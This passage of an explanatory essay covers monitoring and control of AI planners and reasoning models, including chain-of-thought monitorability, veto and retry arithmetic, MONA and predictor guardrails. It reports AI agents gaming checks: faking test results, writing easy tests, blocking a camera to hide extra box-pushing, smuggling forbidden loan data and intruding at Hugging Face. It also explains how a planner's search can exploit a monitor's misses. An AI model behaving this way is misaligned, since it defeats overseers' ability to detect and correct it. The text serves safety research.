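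where ℓ is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each step of a rollout. Training raises the probability of steps that people find realistic and lowers that of the others.

The question that human raters are asked matters a great deal. In a maze, a rollout that passes through a wall reaches the goal in 3 steps instead of 7. A rater asked which rollout is better at the task may choose the shortcut and reinforce the error, while a rater asked which is more realistic will reject it. Similarly, if raters mark a rollout down because it shows an accident, their labels teach the model to forecast fewer accidents than really happen, as the penalty on the training loss did in the earlier calculation.

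RENEW collects comparisons mostly in states where an ensemble's predictions disagree. With 1,600 labels, the share of maze moves that the model predicted correctly rose from 84–88% to 94–97%, depending on maze size. When the queries started from randomly chosen states, it rose to 90–93%. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, while random queries made it worse. Repairing a model takes far fewer labels than training one from scratch, which took about a million labels to match training on 1,000 recorded moves.

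These experiments used small worlds and involved no people; a program that knew the true rules supplied the labels. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's errors, but not what a planner did with them.

In one real case of missed harm, a robotaxi did not model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person. Human judges might help with a case like this, since people notice at once when somebody vanishes between two frames. They would not notice a worker who was never in the picture, because an empty aisle looks realistic. The method is also unlikely to send that aisle to the judges, since it looks for errors where the networks disagree.

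### Keeping the trace out of training

The main recommendation for reasoning models is to leave the chain of thought out of the reward. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. Earlier accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that such a policy needs software to check that it is being followed.

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers also measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer who adopts an architecture without readable reasoning should explain the decision.

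The policy's drawback is that known bad reasoning goes unpenalised. If a model writes that it will fake a test result and then succeeds, training on the outcome alone rewards the whole attempt. The developer has read the plan but may not use it directly as a training signal. The developer may repair the faulty test, but this takes time and can still put indirect pressure on the trace. The policy also doesn't guarantee an informative trace, as Yan and Hewitt found. The traces it preserves can still be valuable. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had it been running.

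Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the architecture;
- how legible the reasoning is;
- how faithfully it reflects the computation;
- what share of harmful behaviour evades the monitor;
- how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

In the audit, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each fully disclosed only the last of the five items on the list and partly disclosed the other four. The list omits training pressure on the chain of thought because outsiders often cannot verify it and developers regard their training methods as commercially sensitive. The disclosures would therefore show that monitorability had declined, but not whether a developer had trained against the chain of thought.

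Part of this policy is easy to adopt for a planning agent. Engineers can train the world model only to predict accurately and keep the penalty's gradient from reaching the model's weights, as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 already do. They can also apply the last of the five measurements by comparing a monitor that sees the rollout with one that sees only the planned actions.

The rest of the policy is harder to apply to planners. A reasoning model whose trace is not penalised may still behave well, because its reward can favour good outcomes. But a planner without any harm term will choose a collision whenever that scores higher, so someone has to stop it every time.

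### A veto and its retries

A monitor like the inspector in the earlier example reads only the winning rollout and can veto the plan. It seems to avoid the dilemma because it changes no weights, but the risk depends on what happens after a rejection.

Suppose five harmful plans score higher than the best safe one, and the monitor has an independent 2% chance of missing the harm in each. The planner proposes its plans from highest score to lowest.

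| After a veto | Harm | Safe delivery | No delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stops | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| The planner may try again, up to 5 proposals in all | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| The planner may try again, up to 6 proposals in all | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| The robot takes a fixed route that engineers checked beforehand | 2% | 98% | 0% |

The first four retries only add risk, and the fifth reaches the safe plan. Since the designers do not know how many harmful plans rank above the safe one, they cannot choose the right retry limit in advance. With unlimited retries, the veto has the same effect as an overwhelming penalty on predicted harm, because the planner works down its list until it finds a plan whose rollout predicts no harm.

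A fixed fallback avoids this, because the monitor checks only one plan and the fallback is the same whatever the result. But it requires a safe default. A delivery robot can usually take the long way or wait for a person, but a car in fast traffic may have no action that is safe in every situation.

Retries are less harmful if each proposal is a fresh random draw. Suppose 90% of a language-model agent's proposals are harmful and the monitor again misses 2% of those. With one attempt per task, a harmful action gets through in 1.8% of tasks and a safe one in 10%. With up to five attempts, the figures are about 7% and 40%. The risk per task and the number of tasks completed both roughly quadruple, so about 15% of the actions that get through are harmful in either case. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where it is easy to ask the model for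 another attempt. But the proposals are no longer fresh random draws if the agent reads why the monitor rejected an earlier one, or if developers train the agent on the rejections.

The same reasoning suggests using a second harm detector only to check the winning plan, rather than adding it to the penalty, when many harmful plans outrank the safe ones. Suppose there are 100 such harmful plans, as in the earlier example, and two detectors each miss 2% of them, independently. If the penalty uses both detectors, there is a 3.9% chance that the planner finds a harmful plan both miss. If the penalty uses one detector and the other checks only the winning plan, with a fixed fallback after an alarm, harm occurs 1.7% of the time. With 10 harmful plans, the two arrangements are almost equal, at about 0.4%.

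Holding one detector back also lets engineers use its alarms to measure how often the penalised planner picks plans that merely look harmless, which in this example is 87% of the time. They lose that measure if they adjust the planner until the alarms stop. This approach requires detectors that do not share an internal state.

### Approval one step at a time

The camera trick benefits the robot only later, when it hits the worker without a penalty. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that removes the incentive for such preparations. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be in the long run. Rewards from later steps are not credited to the action.

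Suppose turning the camera loses the agent 1 point but avoids a 5-point penalty two steps later. Ordinary RL credits the turn with roughly 4 points and makes it more common. Under MONA, the turn earns −1 plus the overseer's approval, so the agent learns it only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea. An overseer who sees no merit in the turn can therefore keep the agent from learning the trick without recognising it.

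Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and ordinary RL led it to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, which involved loan applications, ordinary RL led the model to disguise information it was not supposed to use and carry it from one step to the next. In the third, which is close to the warehouse, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Under ordinary RL, it learned to block the camera's view with a box and then push in more than one. MONA prevented the undesired strategy in all three settings.

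The main objection to MONA is that it limits the agent's foresight to the overseer's. A good strategy that the overseer does not understand earns no approval, and if designers base approval on how things turned out, the agent again has an incentive to use tricks. The loss is greater for a planner, whose purpose is to weigh later consequences. MONA also does not help with the aisle behind the shelving, because every step looks sensible to an overseer who relies on the same faulty forecast.

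### A forecaster without a goal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose separating prediction from action. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain its observations and answer questions with probabilities. It would have no goals and would not be rewarded for the effects of its answers. One proposed use is as a guardrail that blocks another system's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

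Such a predictor has no reason to learn to understate harm, because its training rewards only good explanations and accurate probabilities. It would also weigh several theories by their probability. Suppose it gives 90% to the theory that the aisle behind the shelving is empty, and 10% to the theory that somebody works there half the time. A model that used only the most probable theory would predict no harm. This predictor would put the probability of meeting a worker at 5%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1% would block the route.

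The proposal depends on approximating these probabilities well for the real world, and the paper is a research plan and does not test such a guardrail. A more serious objection is that once the predictor guards an agent, the agent's search will favour actions whose harm the predictor underestimates, even if its forecasts are unbiased on average. So the limits on retries and the fixed fallback would still be necessary. Designers would also need a reliable way to extract what the predictor has inferred about the worker, not merely its forecast of what the camera will show, which is the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

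The table sets out which cause of missed harm each remedy addresses.

| Remedy | Cause of missed harm it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Charge or cutoff for uncertainty | Model errors in unfamiliar places; not errors that all the networks share | Good results on simulated robots (Yu and colleagues; Kidambi and colleagues), measured in reward, not harm |
| Short rollouts from real states | Errors that build up over many steps | Widely used in training; can hide later harm from a run-time planner |
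| Avoiding known errors | Repetition of an error that the robot has observed | Simulated and real robot arms (Vemula and colleagues); the first accident still happens |
| Human judgements of realism | Visibly impossible forecasts | Small simulated worlds with artificial labels (Bhamidipaty and colleagues) |
| Keeping the trace out of training | Forecasts that training has pushed towards harmlessness | Mostly from reasoning models; standard in some world-model designs |
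| Veto with a fixed fallback | Selection of the plans whose harm the monitor misses | Arithmetic only |
| Approval of single steps | Tampering with sensors that pays off later | Three small experiments, one with a camera |
| Predictor trained apart from any goal | Forecasts that training has pushed towards harmlessness; overconfidence in one theory | Proposal without a test of the guardrail |
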